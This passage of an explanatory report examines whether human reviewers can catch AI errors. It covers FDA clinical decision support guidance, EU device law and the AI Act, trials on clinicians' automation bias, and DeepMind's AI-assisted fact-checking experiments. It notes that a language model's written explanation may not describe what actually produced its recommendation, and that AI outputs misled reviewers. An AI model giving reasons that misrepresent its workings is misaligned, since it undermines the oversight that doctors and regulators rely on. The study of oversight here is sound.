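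AI's share of the blame also varies. Lavender itself marked people wrongly, by Abraham's account, and the army chose to act on its marks after very short checks. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot produced a false conclusion, and the analyst wrote it up as an official report. At Minab, the evidence suggests that people failed to update a record and Maven then repeated the outdated information. Removing Maven would not have corrected the record, and a reviewer with unlimited time could still have approved the strike if they read only the target file.

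## Medical device rules: whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation

Whether the user can review the basis for software's recommendation matters much more under American medical device law than under the military rules. If software that advises doctors counts as a device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it, and its maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016 Congress replaced the agency's review with the doctor's for some of this software by excluding it from the definition of a device, partly on the condition that the doctor can review the reasons for its advice.

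### The four criteria

The condition is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the US government website govinfo publishes. A software function is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria, in the FDA's numbering:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
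2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

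The health secretary can bring exempt software back under the device rules by finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first allow at least 30 days for public comment and consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice.

All four criteria concern what the maker intends, so software does not become a device merely because the doctors at one hospital accept all its advice without reading it. The American test is whether the software was meant to make a real review possible, unlike the test in data protection law, which is whether a person really took part in a particular decision.

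### The 2022 guidance and automation bias

The statute does not define "independently review", so developers look to the FDA's guidance, which is not binding. The first final version appeared in September 2022, and automation bias was central to it. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA thought doctors were more likely to accept an answer uncritically if the software gave only one. It therefore held that software naming a specific diagnosis or treatment fails the third criterion, because it directs a doctor's judgement instead of supporting it. Software that gave a risk score for a disease also failed, but software that gave a list of options could pass, even if it ranked them.

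Allowing ranked lists weakens the distinction, because a hurried doctor can accept the first drug on a list as easily as a single recommendation. The list does at least show that there are other options.

The FDA also held that software for time-critical decisions failed both the third and the fourth criteria, because a doctor who must act at once has no time to weigh other information. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), an FDA webinar on the guidance, officials declined to define "time-critical" in hours, because it depends on the disease and the setting. They also confirmed that software built on deep neural networks could meet all four criteria. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, sets no minimum time for the officer.

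Critics objected that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. These critics included the current chairman of the Senate health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that the lawyer Brad Thompson attacked the rule on time-critical decisions in particular. The critics have a good case against the rule on single answers, since one recommendation is still a recommendation. Their case against the rule on time-critical decisions is weaker, because a doctor with no time to review the basis of a recommendation cannot do what the fourth criterion requires.

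### The January 2026 revision

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without first seeking public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes that were more than minor. The agency issued a corrected version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), on 29 January. The four criteria stayed the same, but the agency now interprets or enforces them differently.

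| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score | Fails the third criterion | Same relief, where a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth criterion |
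| Causes of automation bias named | Single answers and urgency | Urgency |
| Description of the algorithm | Its logic or methods | The general approach, which could include logic or methods |

Single answers are arguably acceptable when only one drug suits a patient, because adding unsuitable drugs to make a list does not help the doctor. But someone has to establish that only one drug is suitable, and the doctor may have only the software's output to rely on. The guidance gives examples of "clinically appropriate" single answers but does not define the term.

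In the 2022 webinar, officials classed software as a device if it used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy to identify a specific chemotherapy drug. The 2026 guidance describes a very similar function, telling the doctor that a patient falls within the approved use of a particular chemotherapy drug. It says software with this function is not a device if it also meets the fourth criterion. Because the third criterion now excludes less software, the fourth more often determines whether software counts as a device.

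### A model that explains its own recommendation

Suppose a language model reads the record of a woman with a urinary infection and recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. It gives her doctor three reasons: the drug is a first choice in the guideline, her kidneys work normally, and she has no recorded allergy. But a letter from another hospital describes her severe reaction to this drug three years ago, and the model could not read it because the scan is poor. The doctor finds the explanation sensible and prescribes the drug.

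One of the FDA's examples of software that can benefit from the new relief is a similar tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But guidelines often list several drugs for a urinary infection, so the developer here could not assume that only one was appropriate and might have to make the model list the others. The software must also meet the fourth criterion to qualify for the relief.

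At an FDA town hall in March 2026, someone asked about language models and the fourth criterion. An official replied that such software may qualify if it can "sufficiently enable" a professional to independently review the basis of its recommendations, according to the transcript (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The official restated the criterion without explaining what would be sufficient.

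The doctor can test the model's explanation against her own training, which gives it some value. If the model had recommended the antibiotic for a viral infection, she would have noticed. Her judgement is independent about the medicine but much less so about the patient's history, which she knows only from the model. She could have asked the patient about allergies, but the words "no recorded allergy" made the question seem unnecessary.

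A language model also produces its explanation as further text, with no guarantee that this text describes what led to the recommendation. This weakness did not cause the patient's harm, because even an accurate account of the model's reasons would have left out the letter. An explanation that misdescribes the model's workings can still be useful if it cites a guideline paragraph that the doctor can read for herself.

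The statute requires that she can review the basis for the recommendation, and the FDA recommends showing much more than a written rationale. For the antibiotic, the software or its labelling would need to provide:

- the guideline, with its date or version, so that she can see whom it excludes;
- the patient data the model used, and how they match the guideline's criteria;
- any inputs that were missing, corrupted or unexpected;
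- how the developer built and tested the software, on which patients, and where it performs poorly or nobody has tested it.

The third item matters most here, and the British data regulator's draft list for human reviewers has no equivalent. A notice that the model could not read one document would have led the doctor to read the letter. But software can report only the failures it detects, so no notice would appear if it turned the scan into garbled text and carried on. A fixed script would help by listing every document in the record next to those the model cited.

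Two of the FDA's examples suggest that a fluent explanation would not be enough. Both appear in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the revised text, and describe tools that fail only the fourth criterion. One tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram but does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record or which variables most influenced its advice. The other ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, but doctors cannot open the full study reports or see which studies best match their patient. An explanation that refers to "studies" without providing them has the same defect.

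The FDA treats software as a device if it makes a specific diagnosis from information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. This is a further problem for a model that answers from its training data without retrieving a named guideline. The same problem could arise when the model recommends a drug.

Reading the model's own account of its reasons can therefore be a useful start to an independent review, but it does not amount to one. The doctor also needs the guideline, the relevant parts of the record and a warning about what the model did not read. She needs time as well, and the guidance barely covers this. A urinary infection is not usually time-critical in the FDA's sense, but she may have only four minutes for the appointment. The FDA assumes in its examples of acceptable software that the intended professional has enough time and training. The 2026 text also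 recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first to avoid overloading the doctor. This is sensible, but it means the software also chooses what she sees first.

### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

EU medical device law has no exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating patients. Its risk class depends mainly on the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

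For devices in class IIa and above, an outside assessor called a notified body must be involved before the product goes on sale. The antibiotic software would need this assessment even if it showed the doctor every guideline and every page of the record. Because it needs outside assessment, it is also high-risk under the AI Act and will have to meet the human oversight requirement in Article 14 from August 2028. Good support for the doctor's review can take software out of device regulation in the US, whereas in the EU the manufacturer has to provide that support, among other things.

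Device makers tried to avoid these parallel requirements when the EU amended the AI Act in 2026. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The amendment exempted industrial AI but not medical devices. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, explains in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the AI Act's requirements still apply to devices directly, and that one integrated procedure will check compliance with both laws.

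The Commission has a new power to limit individual AI Act requirements, which recital 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, and it could still use that power to remove some of the overlap. It would be hard to justify limiting all of Article 14, because device law already obliges manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use but does not mention automation bias.

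AI inside a larger product falls under the high-risk rules if it is a "safety component", and the amendment also narrows that term. Recital 7 excludes AI whose only function is something like user assistance or convenience. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* suggests that this could matter for a range of digital health tools. The exclusion would not help the maker of the antibiotic software, because that software is itself the medical device. But a feature that only rewords a scanner's findings for the doctor might count as user assistance, even though she may read the reworded version instead of the original findings.

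In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for AI in medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). If the proposal were adopted, the strength of the oversight requirement would depend on how much of Article 14 the legislators carried over into device law.

### Testing the doctor together with the software

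Regulators recognise that people can make bad decisions even with accurate software. For some software that analyses medical images, US device rules require the maker to assess both how the software performs alone and whether it improves how well people read the images. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is to prioritise how well the human and the AI perform as a team.

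Software that avoids device regulation under the fourth criterion faces no comparable test. The FDA asks for the results of studies that validated the algorithm, and says developers may need usability testing to check whether their design meets the criterion. But at the FDA town hall, an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what this testing should involve. The agency may ask for the evidence if it doubts a product qualifies.

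Validating the algorithm alone cannot show whether the doctor's review works. In a hypothetical example, the antibiotic model is wrong for 50 of 1,000 patients, and doctors never overrule a correct recommendation. Doctors who read only the model's explanation catch 10 of the errors, so 40 patients get the wrong drug. Doctors who also see the guideline and a list of unread documents catch 30, so 20 patients get the wrong drug. The model's accuracy is 95% in both cases, but the second design halves the number of patients given the wrong drug.

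## Clinicians reading with AI: what the trials measured

Researchers have run tests like the one in the antibiotic example on real clinicians. Some measured team accuracy by comparing how often clinicians were right with and without AI across all the cases in the study. Others measured error detection by counting how often clinicians were right when the AI was wrong. Rules that require a human check depend on error detection, but the largest and most encouraging trial, on breast screening in Sweden, measured team accuracy.

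### Mammograms with deliberately wrong suggestions

Radiologists give each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides the patient's follow-up care. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system, but that the researchers had prepared. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build the radiologists' trust in the system, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

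| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, more experienced readers did better, but even the most senior group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. That group averaged over 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). A hospital that tested its staff only with correct AI output would not have learned which of them could catch the AI's errors.

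Nobody in the experiment read without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. Some of the 12 may have been harder to read. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the readings. It isn't clear in which direction the high error rate biased the result, if at all. Readers who noticed several bad suggestions may have become warier than they would be with a tool that is almost always right.

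In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images with the tool (0.44) than without it (0.47).

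Wrong marks did not cause the same harm. The tool marked 14 mammograms that showed no cancer, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of these with its help, compared with 21% alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram with three marks. Six of the ten readers found something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did with the tool. The marks had suspicion scores of 35% at most, which may have reassured the readers.

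Readers can dismiss a wrong mark by looking at the marked spot, but nothing prompts them to look at a cancer the tool left unmarked, just as nothing pointed to the employer's letter that the loan summary left out. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the study was a small pilot, nearly half of the tool's outputs were wrong, and everyone read without AI first.

Experience may help protect clinicians against an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

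*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested having the AI read first and a person read second. The human readers missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, and had flagged the other 13, which the human readers dismissed. The AI and the human readers therefore often missed the same cancers, but these misses alone are not enough to calculate an error detection rate, which also requires the number of AI misses that the human readers caught.

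### Doctors who received wrong advice from a language model

Doctors can quickly check a mark that an AI has made on an image, but checking a diagnosis that a language model gives in confident prose takes much of the reasoning they would need to reach one unaided. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of diagnosis with a language model's help, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output.

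Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ordinary resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Twenty-two doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other 22 received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six. Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% with the unaltered set and 73.3% with the flawed one. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered set and 76.1% with the flawed one.

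These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because the doctors with the flawed set also received good advice on three cases. If they did as well on those three as the other group did overall, they named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

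The course evidently did not make the doctors immune. Sánchez points out that whether it helped at all is unknown, because the trial included no untrained doctors. The trial also had no group working without AI. The problem may not be specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert.

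A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested ways to reduce automation bias. Its 72 doctors, who had training in AI, saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The average score doesn't show whether the doctors reconsidered the doubtful cases for themselves or trusted the red lights.

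Everyone in these two trials could consult a model, so neither trial shows whether access to one helps. Goh and colleagues had already tested that by randomly assigning 50 doctors to work through six written cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4. The median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. GPT-4 is now an old model, and *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer randomised trial in which AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, whether it gave the first or the second opinion, although the doctor and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone. Doctors lower the average when they reject good advice or accept bad advice, but only the second is a failure of oversight.

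### The MASAI screening trial

The strongest evidence for assisted review comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

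In the AI group, the program Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% went to a single reader. The software never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her examination.

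Those radiologists also had the software's detection support, which highlights suspicious findings, so they did not judge the images independently of the software. Anyone who knew the sorting rule could also infer that an examination with one reader had scored below 10. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as a separate third reader, and the radiologists did not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* contrasts the two designs.

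The sorting explains most of the reduction in work. Reading 100 examinations twice each takes 200 readings. If 90 are read once and ten are read twice, the total is 110, or 45% fewer. The trial recorded a 44% reduction.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
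| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False positives, first 80,033 women | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase their rate by more than 20%, the largest increase the researchers would accept. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out a 20% increase but does not establish an improvement, so ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by reporting a 12% reduction as a finding.

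The 29% rise in cancers found at screening is a firmer result. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. But the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm), and it tested only one AI system in one national programme. Non-randomised studies elsewhere also found higher detection rates with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it in Germany, and a rise from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark.

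The interval cancer rate is the closest measure in these studies to an escape rate, because it counts cancers that the software and radiologists together failed to catch, along with some that were not yet visible. But it does not show how many of the software's misses the radiologists caught, or whether they would have caught more without it. The software does miss cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. Under the MASAI rule, the other 12.9% would have gone to a single reader.

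MASAI could have succeeded even if its readers were as easily misled as those in the British study. Suppose a tool marks 90 of 100 cancers. Without the tool, readers find 72 of those 90 (80%) and seven of the ten it misses (70%), for a total of 79. With the tool, they find 81 of the 90 (90%) but only four of the ten (40%), for a total of 85. Screening with the tool therefore finds six more cancers, even though readers catch fewer of the ones it misses. The 70% and 40% are rounded from Taib and colleagues' results, and the other figures are invented.

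This is good for the women, but the weaker check still matters because the benefit depends on the tool staying accurate. If the tool missed more than a quarter of cancers, the same readers would find fewer with it than without it. Hospitals do not always notice when a tool is that poor. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning model that hundreds of American hospitals had installed before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes.

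### Colonoscopy when the AI is off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor checks the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI that highlights suspected growths on the live video can raise this rate substantially. Sánchez reviews one randomised trial of 685 patients in which the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without.

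Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI into routine practice. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

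The study was not randomised, so the fall may not mean that the doctors lost skill. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, and the season or other changes at the centres could have played a part. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have been paying less attention, which is easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

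A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

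| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's adjusted estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a loss that large. But they exclude the smallest growths, where AI helps a good deal and where a decline might show first. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

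The timing also differed, because the Norwegian doctors no longer had AI at all, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term skills, but less so about oversight, because a person who reviews AI output every day is still using AI, as the Polish doctors were.

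Two other studies offer evidence against lasting harm. Okumura and colleagues, whose study Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that detection without AI held steady over three years, although doctors may improve over such a period anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, found that trainees who learned with AI later did better on quality measures. The Polish result is a reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but it does not yet prove that AI erodes it.

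### How team accuracy can rise while error detection falls

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things.

| Study | Team accuracy, with AI and without | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy without AI after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | No | Yes, but with no AI-free comparison | No |
| Taib and colleagues | Not on a realistic mix of cases | Yes | No |
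| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | No | Partly, since the score includes cases with correct advice | No |
| Gommers and colleagues (MASAI) | Yes | No | No |
| Budzyń and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both team accuracy and error detection on the same answers. They built CORA, a language model tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The published counts give this breakdown:

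| | Answers | Doctor right alone | Doctor right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Team accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, but the doctors' accuracy on the questions CORA got wrong fell from 52% to 34%. Overall accuracy still rose because CORA was right on seven of every eight questions. Even when working alone, the doctors did worse on the questions CORA got wrong than on the others. This kind of shared difficulty produces the covariance in the escape formula.

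If the doctors had accepted all of CORA's answers, they would have been right 87.5% of the time instead of 83%. A hospital that judged its doctors only by average accuracy would therefore have reason to prefer those who never disagreed with CORA, even though such doctors would catch none of its errors.

The sources did not reliably protect the doctors from CORA's errors. When a doctor had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the test used exam-style questions rather than real patients. The doctors always answered alone first, so some may have changed their answers on second thought rather than because of CORA.

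The same harm can look trivial or serious depending on the denominator. Doctors gave up a right answer 17 times after CORA gave a wrong one. That is 2% of all 736 answers, but 35% of the 48 in which the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists lost accuracy after seeing AI output in 0.6% of observations. Those observations include cases in which the AI was right, so the figure does not show how often the pathologists resisted a wrong answer.

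*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also reports its results as a share of all assessments. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the cells in a sample. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while correct advice corrected a wrong judgement in only 29.

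## Google DeepMind's experiments with AI-assisted fact-checkers

Most of the clinical studies tested only one form of AI help, so their results could not show which parts helped and which misled. Doctors who used CORA, for example, saw its answer and its sources together. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed different parts of an assistant's output to different groups of reviewers. Their paper, *Human-AI Complementarity*, directly tests whether people are better able to disagree with an AI when they see only its evidence than when they see its verdict.

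### The sentences and the assistant

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was that certain nutrients act as fertilisers for algae. The reviewers, known as raters, decided whether each sentence was accurate and could search the web before answering. They were recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, and screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The researchers scored the raters against reference labels, each decided by a majority of three trained fact-checkers.

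The assistant splits a sentence into separate claims and searches the web for evidence on each. It quotes the most relevant passages, reasons about every claim, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. To check whether strawberries supply a good share of a day's vitamin C, the assistant might find the recommended daily amount on one page and the amount in 100 grams of strawberries on another, then compare the two.

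For each sentence, the researchers ran the assistant 50 times and discarded the runs with formatting mistakes, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict among the remaining runs. The assistant's confidence is the share of these valid runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 31 of 50 valid runs return "accurate", the confidence is 0.62. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the confidence is always at least 0.5.

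The assistant and the system it checked were both Gemini models. The researchers built the assistant by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by people, and an earlier Gemini model wrote the sentences being checked. They did not test an assistant from another developer, so the study cannot show whether using the same model family made the assistant worse at spotting Gemini's errors. The assistant's web search reduces this risk, because a web page can contradict an error that both models learned in training.

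### Giving people only the doubtful sentences

In the first experiment, 475 raters worked without help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, while the assistant's own verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. A majority vote among the five or so raters who saw each sentence was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). This was still less accurate than the assistant, so a company that cared only about average accuracy would have used the assistant alone.

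The researchers found a use for the human raters by dividing the work according to the assistant's confidence. They kept the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and gave the other 280 sentences to the raters. On those 280, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Using the raters' answers there added about 30 correct verdicts and raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

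This worked because the assistant's confidence predicted its accuracy fairly well, and because people had less difficulty than the assistant with the sentences it handled poorly. The researchers chose 0.62 after seeing which thresholds did best and had no separate set of sentences to test it on, so the true gain may be a little smaller. Various other thresholds below 0.74 also produced a gain.

Routing by confidence improved the combined result, but it is seriously flawed as oversight because no person reviews more than half of the AI's mistakes. The published percentages imply that the assistant made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above 0.62, which people don't check. The lorry with the 94% score would also have gone unreviewed under the "human by exception" approach to targeting. Routing by confidence would also fail any rule that requires a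 person to consider every decision, as the British data regulator's draft guidance does.

### Nine forms of help

For the second experiment, the researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and each of the other nine saw a different selection from the assistant's output. The table gives the main results for the 280 doubtful sentences. The scores are for individual raters, so the unaided figure is lower than the majority vote's 71.3%. "No clear change" means that the difference from the unaided group was not statistically significant.

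| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% (better) | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
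| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results with selected quotes improved raters' overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the assistant was right, but lost most of that gain when it was wrong. Their overall score of 69.8% implies they were right on about 45% of the sentences the assistant got wrong, compared with 61.5% for people working alone. Across the 280 sentences, that is about 25 more correct answers where the assistant was right and about 18 fewer where it was wrong.

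The raters over-relied on the assistant despite being told in the instructions that it was still learning and made mistakes, and warned on screen that its output could be misleading. These warnings are roughly what a provider might offer to meet the AI Act's awareness requirement.

The assistant's mistakes still misled raters in a further test that offered a bonus for accuracy. Raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided raters did better on the sentences the assistant got wrong (67.1% correct, up from 61.4% without the bonus), so the bonus did make people try harder. But raters who saw the assistant's quotes, reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

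The quotes probably helped because they saved raters some searching without telling them what to conclude. A quote can also be useful even when the assistant has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. But the result of 64.0% against 61.5% does not prove that evidence-only assistance is harmless, since a modest loss could go undetected in groups this small. Every form of help also made raters slower, and quotes slowed them more than some of the other forms did.

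### What practice changed

The researchers repeated the evidence-only assistance condition with 264 raters to get enough ratings per sentence for majority votes. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and combining it with the assistant's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy overall. This was the study's best result, two percentage points above the 89.3% achieved when unaided raters judged the doubtful sentences.

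However, some of the gain could have come from practice rather than the quotes. The 89.3% came from the first experiment, whereas anyone who had taken part in the earlier rounds could join the repeat.

In a third round of experiments, the same pool of raters, now more experienced, did the task with and without help. Unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. When the researchers combined the unaided raters' majority votes with the assistant's confident verdicts, accuracy reached 90.3%. When the raters were given quotes, it was 90.5%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Practice alone may explain much of the earlier two-point gain.

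On the doubtful sentences, the fullest form of help now made experienced raters less accurate. Those who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those who worked alone. An organisation that tested an assistant only when its staff were new could keep using it long after it had begun to make their work worse. Loan officers and radiologists do the same kind of check every day, so the third round is probably a better guide to them than the second.

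### How far a fact-check resembles a review

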